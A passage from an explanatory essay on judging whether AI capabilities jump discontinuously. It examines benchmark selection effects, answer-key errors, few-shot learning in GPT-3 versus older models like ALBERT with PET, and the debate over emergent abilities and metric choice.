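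A more realistic set would contain both possible and impossible questions. Suppose contributors write 10,000 questions. None of the five models can answer half of them, and each model has a 20% chance of answering each of the others correctly. The models would score 10% on the full set. The filter keeps all 5,000 impossible questions but only about 1,640 of the others, so the models score about 5% when retested on the remaining questions. This is within the range of the four filter models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, although the example is far too simple to explain their results.

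The filter also puts the models used in it at a disadvantage. A sixth model might be just as capable on average, but have chances of success unrelated to which questions the other five can sometimes answer. It would score 10% on the filtered set, and so appear twice as good as the others. A similar effect may explain part of the gap between o3-mini, which was not used in the filter, and o1, which was.

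Questions with wrong answer keys are another problem. They will nearly always pass the filter, because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail it. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts on Humanity's Last Exam had involved a wrong key, they would have made up about 16% of the 13,000 that passed. Human review should remove many of these, but Phan and colleagues didn't expect reviewers to check a full solution if it would take more than five minutes. In a later audit, they estimated that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions. The experts may be wrong in some of those cases, but the disagreements make very high scores on the benchmark hard to interpret.

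Scores have risen far more since launch than the selection effect can explain. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In 2026, *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61.4%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%. The launch scores came from a retest, so they already include the rebound from the filter. Newer models may gain a few more points because the filter did not select against them, but that can't account for a rise of nearly 50 points. The selection effect mainly distorts the start of the record, which a calculation of years of progress would use as its baseline.

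### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, was also very hard for models at its launch in November 2024, when every model scored below 2% (Digital Applied, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The problems fall into four tiers, and Tier 4 is the hardest.

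Scores then rose quickly. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that Google's model set records of 29% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 10% on Tier 4. Claude Fable 5 had reached roughly 88% on Tier 4 by June 2026, according to Digital Applied.

The figures of 10% and 88% come from different versions of the test. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

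It corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven others. If all 19 errors had caused the scoring program to reject a correct answer, even a model that solved every problem would have scored only 62% on the old version. Some of the rise from 10% to 88% may therefore come from the corrections. To calculate years of progress, a researcher would have to rescore the older models on the corrected problems, or at least leave out the faulty ones.

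There are other reasons to read the scores with care. A zero on a problem can mean that the model reached its limit of one million tokens before submitting an answer. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

Epoch AI has since built a benchmark of 68 mathematics problems that had no known solution as of August 2026, so every earlier score is zero by definition. The first solution to any of them would be a real achievement, but the formula would value it at infinite years of progress. The zero is also weak evidence of how good AI already was at open problems, because the benchmark excluded any problem that an AI system was known to have solved by that date.

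### "No discontinuity found" and "not assessable"

On LAMBADA, GPT-3 was about three and a half years ahead of a rough trend, and "no substantial discontinuity found" fairly describes that result. This is a claim about how fast scores rose, and better data on earlier systems could show that it is wrong.

Natural Questions should be entered as "not assessable". Depending on the invented data point, GPT-3 was four months late, three years early or almost 18 years early, and the record gives no reason to prefer any of these answers. A record of only zeros is also not assessable, even though the formula gives an infinite jump. A new benchmark becomes assessable only when it has at least two scores clearly above the floor, from tests that used the same questions under the same conditions.

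The two labels need separate columns in any count of discontinuities. Suppose a survey covers 20 abilities, only four have a usable trend, and one of those four shows a discontinuity. Recording the other 16 as "no discontinuity" would give a rate of 5%, but the rate among abilities with a usable trend is 25%. The true share for all 20 could be anywhere from 5% to 85%.

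## Telling a new ability from an old one that nobody had tested

An ability may have no earlier scores because earlier systems lacked it, or because they had it and nobody tested them for it. One way to find out is to test an older system. Schick and Schütze did this in *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (September 2020), four months after the GPT-3 paper, for GPT-3's SuperGLUE score from 32 labelled examples per task.

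"It's Not Just Size That Matters: Small Language Models Are Also Few-Shot Learners" tested ALBERT, a 223-million-parameter model released before GPT-3. After training on 32 examples per task, ALBERT scored 74.0 on the SuperGLUE test set, or 75.4 with an iterative version of the method. GPT-3, which is 785 times larger, had scored 71.8. But training changed ALBERT's weights, while GPT-3 learned from its examples without any weight changes. So whether GPT-3's ability was new depends on whether its definition allows weight changes.

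### How pattern-exploiting training works

ALBERT is a masked language model, which means that it learned by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. GPT-3 sees only the words that come before. Schick and Schütze trained ALBERT with a method of theirs called pattern-exploiting training (PET), which turns each task into filling in a blank:

1. The researcher writes several patterns for the task. For judging restaurant reviews, one pattern might add "It was ___." to the review. The researcher also picks a word for each answer, such as "great" for a positive review and "terrible" for a negative one.
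2. For each pattern, the researcher fine-tunes three copies of the model on the 32 labelled examples, so that the right word becomes more probable in the blank.
3. The fine-tuned copies jointly label a larger set of unlabelled examples, up to 20,000 per task. Each label is a set of probabilities, such as 80% positive and 20% negative.
4. An ordinary classifier, also based on ALBERT, trains on these machine-made labels and becomes the final system.

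The probability of an answer y in steps 2 and 3 comes from the scores that the model gives to the candidate words:

probability of y = e^(s(y)) ÷ the sum of e^(s(y′)) over all possible answers y′

where s(y) is the raw score for y's word in the blank. In the iterative version, each copy trains again on examples that a random selection of the other copies labelled with most confidence, and the training set grows each round.

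The unlabelled text had little effect on the score. On three of the eight tasks, the fine-tuned copies averaged 68.0 without steps 3 and 4, compared with 66.6 for the final classifier. Those steps are useful mainly because they give the user one small model instead of a large collection.

### How much the ALBERT result proves

ALBERT's lead over GPT-3 is fragile, so it is safer to say that ALBERT matched GPT-3 than that it beat it. Without the iterative version of PET, the whole lead comes from two tasks, CB (judging whether a text supports a claim) and WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to). The two models are level on the other six tasks taken together. The lead also depends on which training examples are used. With three different random training sets, ALBERT with PET averaged 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6 on the same three tasks, while GPT-3 averaged 65.4.

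Matching GPT-3 is still enough to show that an older model could get this score from so few labels. It also took the right training method, as the averages on CB, RTE and MultiRC show. (RTE asks whether one text follows from another, and MultiRC asks whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct.)

| System | Labelled examples per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT with patterns only | 0 | 38.5 |
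| ALBERT with ordinary fine-tuning | 32 | 43.0 |
| ALBERT with PET | 32 | 66.6 |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 32 | 65.4 |

Elicitation means the prompts, tools or training that get a model to show what it can do. Someone who tested ALBERT with ordinary fine-tuning would have found it 22 points behind GPT-3 and concluded that the older model lacked the ability. With PET and the same number of labels, ALBERT scored one point higher than GPT-3.

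Something similar happened with BERT-Large on IMDb, a benchmark of film reviews that are either positive or negative. In *Distilling BERT into Simple Neural Networks with Unlabeled Transfer Data* (2019), the model was right 50% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 labelled reviews of each kind, no better than guessing. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019), it was right 88% of the time after fine-tuning on only 20 labelled reviews. The first paper also reports that accuracy improved drastically once the model had been trained to predict the text of the reviews. The score of 50% therefore reflected one way of training BERT-Large and was weak evidence of what the model could learn.

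ALBERT's score needed a method that didn't exist until after GPT-3 for only three of the eight tasks, where Schick and Schütze had to extend PET to answers longer than one token. For the other five they used regular PET, which they had introduced in January 2020. PET averages 65.4 on those five tasks and GPT-3 averages 62.3, so anyone who thought to try it could have matched GPT-3 on them before GPT-3 came out.

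A better objection is that Schick and Schütze picked ALBERT because it did best on SuperGLUE among masked models when trained on all the labelled data. RoBERTa, another older model, averaged eight points lower on the three tasks in the table. Reporting the best of several older models is fine for showing that the ability existed, but it makes the ability look more common than it was.

### Few-label results before GPT-3

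Researchers had been getting good scores from small numbers of labels for at least three years before GPT-3. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, then froze its weights and trained a small classifier on the numbers the model computed as it processed a sentence. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) introduced ULMFiT, which pretrains a language model on Wikipedia, continues the training on text from the task and then fine-tunes the model on the labels.

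*Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* describes UDA, a method that needs even fewer labels. It translates unlabelled reviews into French and back, then trains the model to give the same answer for both versions. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) later introduced PET.

| First posted | System | Task | Labels | Result |
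|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Classifier on a frozen language model | Positive or negative sentences from film reviews | About 12 | Matched earlier systems trained on the full dataset |
| January 2018 | ULMFiT | IMDb film reviews | 100 | Matched training from scratch on 10 times as many labels, or 100 times as many when it also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews |
| April 2019 | UDA with BERT-Large | IMDb film reviews | 20 | 4.20% errors, against 4.32% for the best system before BERT, trained on 25,000 labels |
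| January 2020 | PET with RoBERTa | Sorting news into four topics | 10 | 87.5% correct, against 25.0% with ordinary fine-tuning |

The UDA and PET figures come from later revisions of the papers, so the exact numbers may be newer than the dates in the table.

GPT-3 needed about 2,000 times fewer labels than BERT-Large to reach a fixed SuperGLUE score, but the earlier results make this jump on the chart less surprising. ULMFiT had already reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of 100 in January 2018, and UDA by a factor of 1,250 in April 2019. If the reduction had kept growing exponentially at that rate, it would have reached a factor of 2,000 about three months after UDA, roughly ten months before GPT-3.

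That estimate is too crude to show that GPT-3 was late, because each saving is measured against a different kind of baseline and SuperGLUE is much harder than telling good film reviews from bad ones. But it suggests that GPT-3 stood out on the SuperGLUE chart partly because nobody had entered few-label results for older models.

The early successes were also limited to text classification, and the methods did worse when the categories were harder to tell apart. On MNLI, a benchmark similar to RTE but with three possible answers, PET got only 41.8% right with 10 labeled examples and needed 100 to reach 74.7%. No earlier system had shown good results with few labels across a range of tasks nearly as wide as GPT-3's.

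### Learning with no change to the weights

If the ability must not involve any weight changes, far fewer results from before GPT-3 qualify. GPT-2 had three scores from prompts with worked examples, all poor. The 2017 system is a borderline case because its language model stayed fixed but the researchers trained a separate classifier for each task.

Schick and Schütze also tried putting examples in an older model's prompt. ALBERT accepts only 512 tokens, too few for 32 examples, so they used XLNet, a model from 2019. XLNet got 88.7% right on CB and 60.4% on RTE with PET, but 56.3% and 49.5% with the same 32 examples in the prompt and no training. RTE has two possible answers, so 49.5% is no better than guessing. This is weak evidence because it covers only one model and two tasks, but it is consistent with GPT-2's results.

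A later retest is a reason not to treat such failures as final. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) describes a test of DeBERTa, a masked language model, on the same tasks as GPT-3. Researchers had assumed that models of this type could not learn from examples in a prompt. With a simple change to the input format and no further training, DeBERTa could. It was clearly better than GPT-3 at language understanding and much worse at answering factual questions from memory. The result shows that an entire family of models could have the ability for years before anybody ran a suitable test. It doesn't prove that any model had the ability before GPT-3, because DeBERTa dates from the same year.

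A successful retest proves that an older model had an ability, while a failed one only shows that a particular way of testing didn't bring it out. On present evidence, the answer for GPT-3 depends on the definition as follows:

| Definition of the ability | Evidence from older models | New in GPT-3? |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on a text classification task from 10 to 100 labels | The 2017 system, ULMFiT, UDA and PET | No |
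| About 72 on SuperGLUE from 32 labels per task | ALBERT with PET, tested after GPT-3 | No, but nobody had tested for it |
| Good scores on many kinds of task with no weight changes | GPT-2's poor scores and XLNet's failure | Probably |

### When a narrow definition creates novelty

Adding "no weight changes" to the definition turns an old ability into a new one, which could be a way of rigging the answer. AI Impacts faced this problem when it chose metrics for its survey of technological progress, and it left out metrics that somebody could construct to contain a jump. Its deliberately silly example was the average weekly rate at which one grocery store delivers seltzer to one street, over the period when a household there discovers that the store has the cheapest seltzer. The rate jumps only because the metric specifies the store, the street and the dates so narrowly.

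One could also make GPT-3 the first of its kind by adding enough conditions, as one could for almost any system. Requiring good scores on eight varied tasks would exclude ULMFiT and UDA, and prohibiting weight changes would exclude ALBERT with PET. If the 2017 system still seemed too close to GPT-3, prohibiting separate classifiers would exclude it.

A condition is less suspicious if people had a reason to care about it before they saw the result. "No weight changes" meets this standard, because OpenAI had already tested GPT-2 this way in 2019. Brown and colleagues also argue that the condition matters in practice, because people want to use language models for many tasks, from correcting grammar to critiquing a short story, and it's hard to collect a large labelled dataset for each one.

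That argument works against ordinary fine-tuning but not against PET, which also needs only 32 labels. In practice, PET requires more work from the user, who has to write patterns for each task, train for several hours on a graphics processor and end up with a separate model for that task. A GPT-3 user types some examples into the same model that everybody else uses, gets an answer, and can change tasks halfway through a conversation. The 2020 version of PET was also mainly for choosing among given answers, and Schick and Schütze left tasks such as writing text to future work.

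Changing the weights can be the better choice for a single classification task that will be run many times. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports results on RAFT, a benchmark of 11 tasks that resemble real commercial uses, with 50 labelled examples each. A fine-tuned model called T-Few scored 75.8%, compared with 73.5% for people and 62.7% for GPT-3. Ruling out weight changes is therefore reasonable for somebody interested in flexibility, but not for somebody who wants the most accurate classifier from 50 labels.

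### Prompts chosen with extra labelled data

A few-shot score can also depend on more labelled data than the prompt contains. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) point out that researchers often try many prompts on a large set of labelled questions and keep the best. They call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the researcher must choose the prompt using only the few examples. Perez and colleagues count GPT-3's published results as tuned because Brown and colleagues had used separate labelled questions to choose between prompts.

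To see how much the extra labels help, Perez and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they had about 12 candidate prompts and five labelled examples. One way to choose a prompt from so little data is cross-validation. The researcher leaves out each example in turn, measures the model's loss when it predicts the missing answer from the other four examples, and keeps the prompt with the lowest average loss.

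Prompts chosen this way, or with a similar method, scored five to seven percentage points below the best prompts chosen with extra labels. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Perez and colleagues also tried using up to 40 examples on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, but that didn't clearly help either.

Differences of this size can distort a calculation of years of progress. LAMBADA scores had been rising by nearly five points a year before GPT-3, so an advantage of five to seven points would equal more than a year of progress on that benchmark. The distortion is largest when researchers tuned the prompts for the new model but not for the old ones.

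Fine-tuning has the same problem. ADAPET, a successor to PET that also used ALBERT, scored 77.3 on SuperGLUE's development questions, ahead of PET's 74.1. When Perez and colleagues chose two of ADAPET's training settings using only the 32 examples, its average fell to between 73.0 and 73.4. The apparent progress from PET to ADAPET had depended on labels beyond those 32 examples.

Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that PET avoids the problem because it combines patterns instead of needing to find the best one. They wrote 23 patterns for each of three tasks and trained on 10 or 100 labels. PET beat even the best single pattern, and its accuracy hardly changed when more than half of its patterns contained random words. It also came close to non-expert people on 7 of the 11 tasks in RAFT, a benchmark with no extra labels available for tuning. These results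 come from PET's inventors, but they make it unlikely that extra labels explain the older models' success. The criticism applies more strongly to GPT-3's in-context scores, because they depend on choosing one good prompt.

### In-context learning as better prediction

Few-shot tests depend on the choice of tasks and prompts. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used a measure that needs neither. Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier ones because they have more to go on, and the size of this improvement indicates how much a model learns from what it has read:

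in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. A more negative score means more learning, but it's simpler to give the size of the drop. After training, the drop was about 0.4 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). This means that the model gives the right token a probability about 1.5 times higher, on a geometric average, at the 500th position than at the 50th.

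Olsson and colleagues found almost no relation between this score and model size. The drop was about 0.4 nats for models ranging from a tiny one with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. Only one-layer models learned much less. The improvement appeared suddenly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed constant.

The sudden improvement coincided with the formation of induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. Removing these heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models is only correlational. If the finding holds generally, GPT-2 and other older models with several layers already had a basic form of in-context learning.

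This can be consistent with the finding by Brown and colleagues that larger models gained much more from worked examples, because the two results measure different things. Large models predict better than small ones throughout a text, but most of their lead appears within the first ten tokens, before the range that the score covers. They also start from a lower loss, so a further drop of 0.4 nats is probably harder for them. And an average over ordinary text can hide large differences on particular tasks. A two-layer model with the same score as a large one would still do very badly on most of the tests given to GPT-3.

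The score is easy to compute for older models, so it could in principle supply the missing trend for in-context learning. But if it barely changes between model generations, the calculation gives no meaningful number of years, as with scores stuck at the floor.

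## Scores too coarse to show gradual improvement

Judging by its scores, GPT-3's arithmetic ability seems to have appeared all at once. Brown and colleagues gave each of their eight models 2,000 random problems of each type, with worked examples in the prompt. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time and scored under 10% on every other type. The largest, with 175 billion, solved every two-digit addition problem.

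| Problem type | 13 billion parameters (% correct) | 175 billion parameters (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | About 50 | 100 |
| Two-digit subtraction | About 50 | 98.9 |
| Three-digit addition | Under 10 | 80.2 |
| Three-digit subtraction | Under 10 | 94.2 |
| Two-digit multiplication | Under 10 | 29.2 |
| Four-digit addition | Under 10 | 25.5 |
| Single-digit combinations, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | Under 10 | 21.3 |

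Memorised answers explain very little of GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

There are two reasons to doubt that the ability appeared suddenly. First, each of the smaller models is 1.7 to 2.8 times as large as the one before it, but the largest is 13.5 times as large as the next largest, and Brown and colleagues trained no model in between. Scores could have risen steadily across that gap or jumped somewhere within it, and the table would look the same. Second, an answer counted only if it was exactly right, so a model that got four digits out of five scored no better than one that wrote nonsense.

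### How exact-match scoring turns steady gains into a jump

Suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long, and that a model which has been right so far gets the next token right with probability p. The chance that the whole answer is right is

exact-match score = p^L

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives the apparent thresholds in test scores this way. The formula does not require the steps to be independent, because p is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps succeeded.

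| Chance of getting each token right | Five-token answers fully correct | Ten-token answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% |

When all five tokens of an answer must be correct, raising per-token accuracy from 0.2 to 0.5 adds about three points to the score, while an equal gain from 0.5 to 0.8 adds almost 30.

Coarse scores can badly distort a calculation of years of progress. For example, three models released a year apart might have per-token accuracies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Measured per token, progress is steady and the third model's discontinuity is zero. Measured by exact match with a linear trend, the third model is 8.6 years ahead on five-token answers and 108 years ahead on ten-token answers. AI Impacts would call the 108-year jump a large discontinuity. With an exponential trend in exact-match scores,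 the third model is about half a year behind the trend for either length.

Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. A model usually gets full marks for a question if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other, and no marks otherwise. On a question with two options, a model gets no marks as that probability rises from 0.30 to 0.49, then full marks once it reaches 0.51. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark reports only how often a continuous hidden score exceeds a cut-off. If most questions are about equally hard, a model can cross the cut-off on many of them at nearly the same time.

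### Emergent abilities and the case against them

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named abilities that seem to appear suddenly in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, calling an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a chart of scores against model size or training compute, the score stays near zero or chance up to some threshold, then rises well above chance. They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

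Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of emergence from earlier work, many of them from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language model tests. They report that in GPT-3, three-digit addition and subtraction emerged at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit problems at 175 billion. The 13-billion model got fewer than one in ten three-digit problems right, so "emergence" here means only that accuracy has risen above near zero.

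Wei and colleagues had also considered whether scoring explained the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers fell with size even while their scores stayed near the floor. But the researchers thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the scoring could explain nearly everything. Their model starts from the observation that loss usually falls smoothly as models grow:

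loss per token = (N/c)^α

exact-match score ≈ e^(−L × loss per token)

where N is the number of parameters, L is the length of the answer, and c and α are constants, with α negative. The second line has the same form as p^L, since the chance of a right token is e^(−loss). A smooth fall in loss therefore gives a score that stays near zero and then shoots up, and the rise looks sharper for longer answers. Too few test questions make it look sharper still, by rounding small success rates down to zero, and so do gaps between the largest models.

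Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the answers by exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the jump became a smooth improvement. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right.

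This is good evidence that arithmetic improved across GPT-3's smaller models in ways the original scores did not show, but weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth up to the largest model. Only four models were publicly available, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. No metric could have shown a sharp change between those two sizes.

For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published scores. They found that two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench. This figure would be more informative if we knew how many of the tasks used those two metrics.

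They also searched for jumps with an emergence score, which works much like a calculation of years of progress:

emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ typical change from one model size to the next

with a minus sign if performance fell as models grew. The typical change is a median, so one large jump hardly affects it. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. But the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an ability had to score above 100 to count, and calls this notably stringent. If a test's scores typically move by one point from model to model, even a leap from 0% to 100% gives an emergence score of only 100, and so wouldn't qualify. The survey also rejects the claim that changing the metric made the abilities "evaporate".

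Schaeffer and colleagues also made "emergent" abilities appear in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing suitable metrics. This proves that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps in language models.

### Tipping points in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for jumps that a change of metric would not remove. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. For the three main models, they saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens and tested each copy on 12 benchmarks. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

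On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at their lowest level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Another 28 models, all with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training, remained close to chance on the same four.

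Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability the model gave to the right option, had the same tipping point. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in LaMDA, a family of Google models. The Brier score for a question is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and that option's true value (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

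The Brier score did improve before the tipping point, but it can do so without the model learning anything about the questions. On a test with four options, the average score improves from 1.5 to 0.75 if a model goes from being certain of option A every time to giving each option 25%. Du and colleagues found that their models got no better than 0.75 until the loss fell to about 2.2. They make the same objection to the LaMDA results. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than giving every option equal probability, though this depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

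These results are a serious problem for the view that jumps are only a matter of scoring, but Du and colleagues used continuous metrics for only two of the four benchmarks, both multiple-choice. They did not use one for GSM8K, which requires an exact final answer and is therefore the benchmark to which the argument from p^L applies most directly. The scores also climbed gradually after the tipping point, so they show a bend in the curve rather than a sudden leap.

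The study also undermines the original definition of emergence. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one. Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. The threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to GPT-3, because loss figures from different model families aren't directly comparable.

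### Training runs that split into successes and failures

All of these studies compare individual models, usually one for each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. In their main experiment, they trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

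At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs adding the longer numbers well and others failing badly. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, and a researcher who trains one model per size will probably see something close to it. Depending on the seed, a chart of scores against size could show either a sudden breakthrough or a steady rise.

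Suppose successful runs score 80% and failed ones 0%, and the chance of success rises from 10% to 50% over five model sizes, in steps of ten points. The average score then rises by eight points per step, but each individual model scores either 0% or 80%.

To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous metric, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, and still found both clusters.

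They then tried a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they made 80 copies, randomised part of the final layers differently in each, and continued training them on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored near 0% on MMLU. With 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near 0% and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The loss on MMLU questions also formed clusters, but the ordinary training loss did not.

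Zhao and colleagues see problems for both sides. Schaeffer and colleagues expected continuous metrics to smooth out the jumps, but here they did not. Some smaller models had already succeeded, so breakthroughs do not appear at a fixed model size. A different sudden change came with depth. No one-layer model could add the longer numbers, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers.

It is hard to know how far this applies to large models. The addition models were tiny, and the two clusters of MMLU scores mostly reflect whether a copy could answer in the required format. Nobody has trained a model of GPT-3's size hundreds of times. Brown and colleagues trained one model at each size, so their results don't show whether a second 13-billion-parameter model would also have failed at three-digit addition.

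### The dispute in 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of research into the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside models during single training runs. According to the review, it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

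If coarse scores hide gradual improvement, smoother metrics should make the performance of larger models easier to predict, and they often do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 sets of training data, in which continuous metrics made five benchmarks, including MMLU, more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the target compute. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that extrapolating scores on particular tasks remains difficult even with carefully built metrics.

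A Korean benchmark shows how hard it can be to interpret a single case. For *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) wrote programs that generate questions about Korean dates and customs. The benchmark has two sets of 50 questions. In one set, a model has to work out a person's zodiac animal in up to seven steps, using clues such as how politely two people speak to each other.

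Son and colleagues report scores near zero for models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a sharp rise above that. That threshold looks too high by their own formula, which estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Qwen2.5-14B, where they place the start of the rise, the formula gives 6 × 14 billion × 18 trillion, or about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

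They suggest that the jump comes from errors accumulating over the steps. A language model judged each answer and recorded the first step that went wrong, so one can check how many answers were still right before the final step. The figures for the zodiac questions are:

| Model | Right until the final step (%) | Right at the end (%) | Success on the final step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 22 | 2 | 9 |
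| Qwen2.5-14B | 28 | 12 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28 | 20 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 32 | 100 |
| o1 | 56 | 56 | 100 |

Accumulated errors explain why all the final scores are low, but they don't explain the jump very well. The first three models were about equally good until the final step, where most of the difference between them arose, although that step only requires dividing a year by 12. Similarly, Son and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to the weaker models' results predicted the five best models' results well at every step except the last. They expect that splitting the tasks into smaller steps would make the trend linear, but they did not test this. Each set has 50 questions, and EXAONE's 9% is one success out of 11, so the benchmark is weak evidence for either side.

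### Measuring success rates below the floor

Researchers can see progress that a coarse test hides by changing the metric, or by keeping the metric and giving the model many more tries. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a model that scores zero on a single attempt may still succeed once in ten thousand attempts.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned this into a method called PassUntil. The researcher generates answers to a question until a fixed number r of them (usually one or two) are correct, then estimates the success rate as

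PU = r ÷ K

where K is the number of answers generated. An easy question needs only a few tries and a hard one can need thousands, so most of the computing goes where the success rate is lowest. Hu and colleagues stopped at 100,000 tries. If all of them fail, the true rate is probably below 0.003%, by the same 3/n rule as for test questions.

The probability that the model gives to a single correct answer takes less computation to measure, but it may not equal the same number. Many tasks have more than one correct answer, such as different programs that do the same job, and a model can often produce the same text from different sequences of tokens.

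Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. If the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly with size, the success rate should follow

PU = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where N is again the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants that depend on the task. Plotting log(−log PU) against log N should then give a straight line, which one can extend to larger models. Before training the 2.4-billion model, they used the smaller ones to predict its success rates, with some help from the smaller models' loss on the hardest questions:

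| Task | Predicted success rate (%) | Actual success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs), first series | 5.987 | 5.990 |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402 | 4.279 |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Emoji Movie (name a film from emojis), second series | 0.311 | 0.261 |

The first prediction is almost exact, but the last is 19% too high. All four success rates are low. The predictions show a regular trend below the level that an ordinary test would detect. They do not show that the trend would continue until the models became useful.

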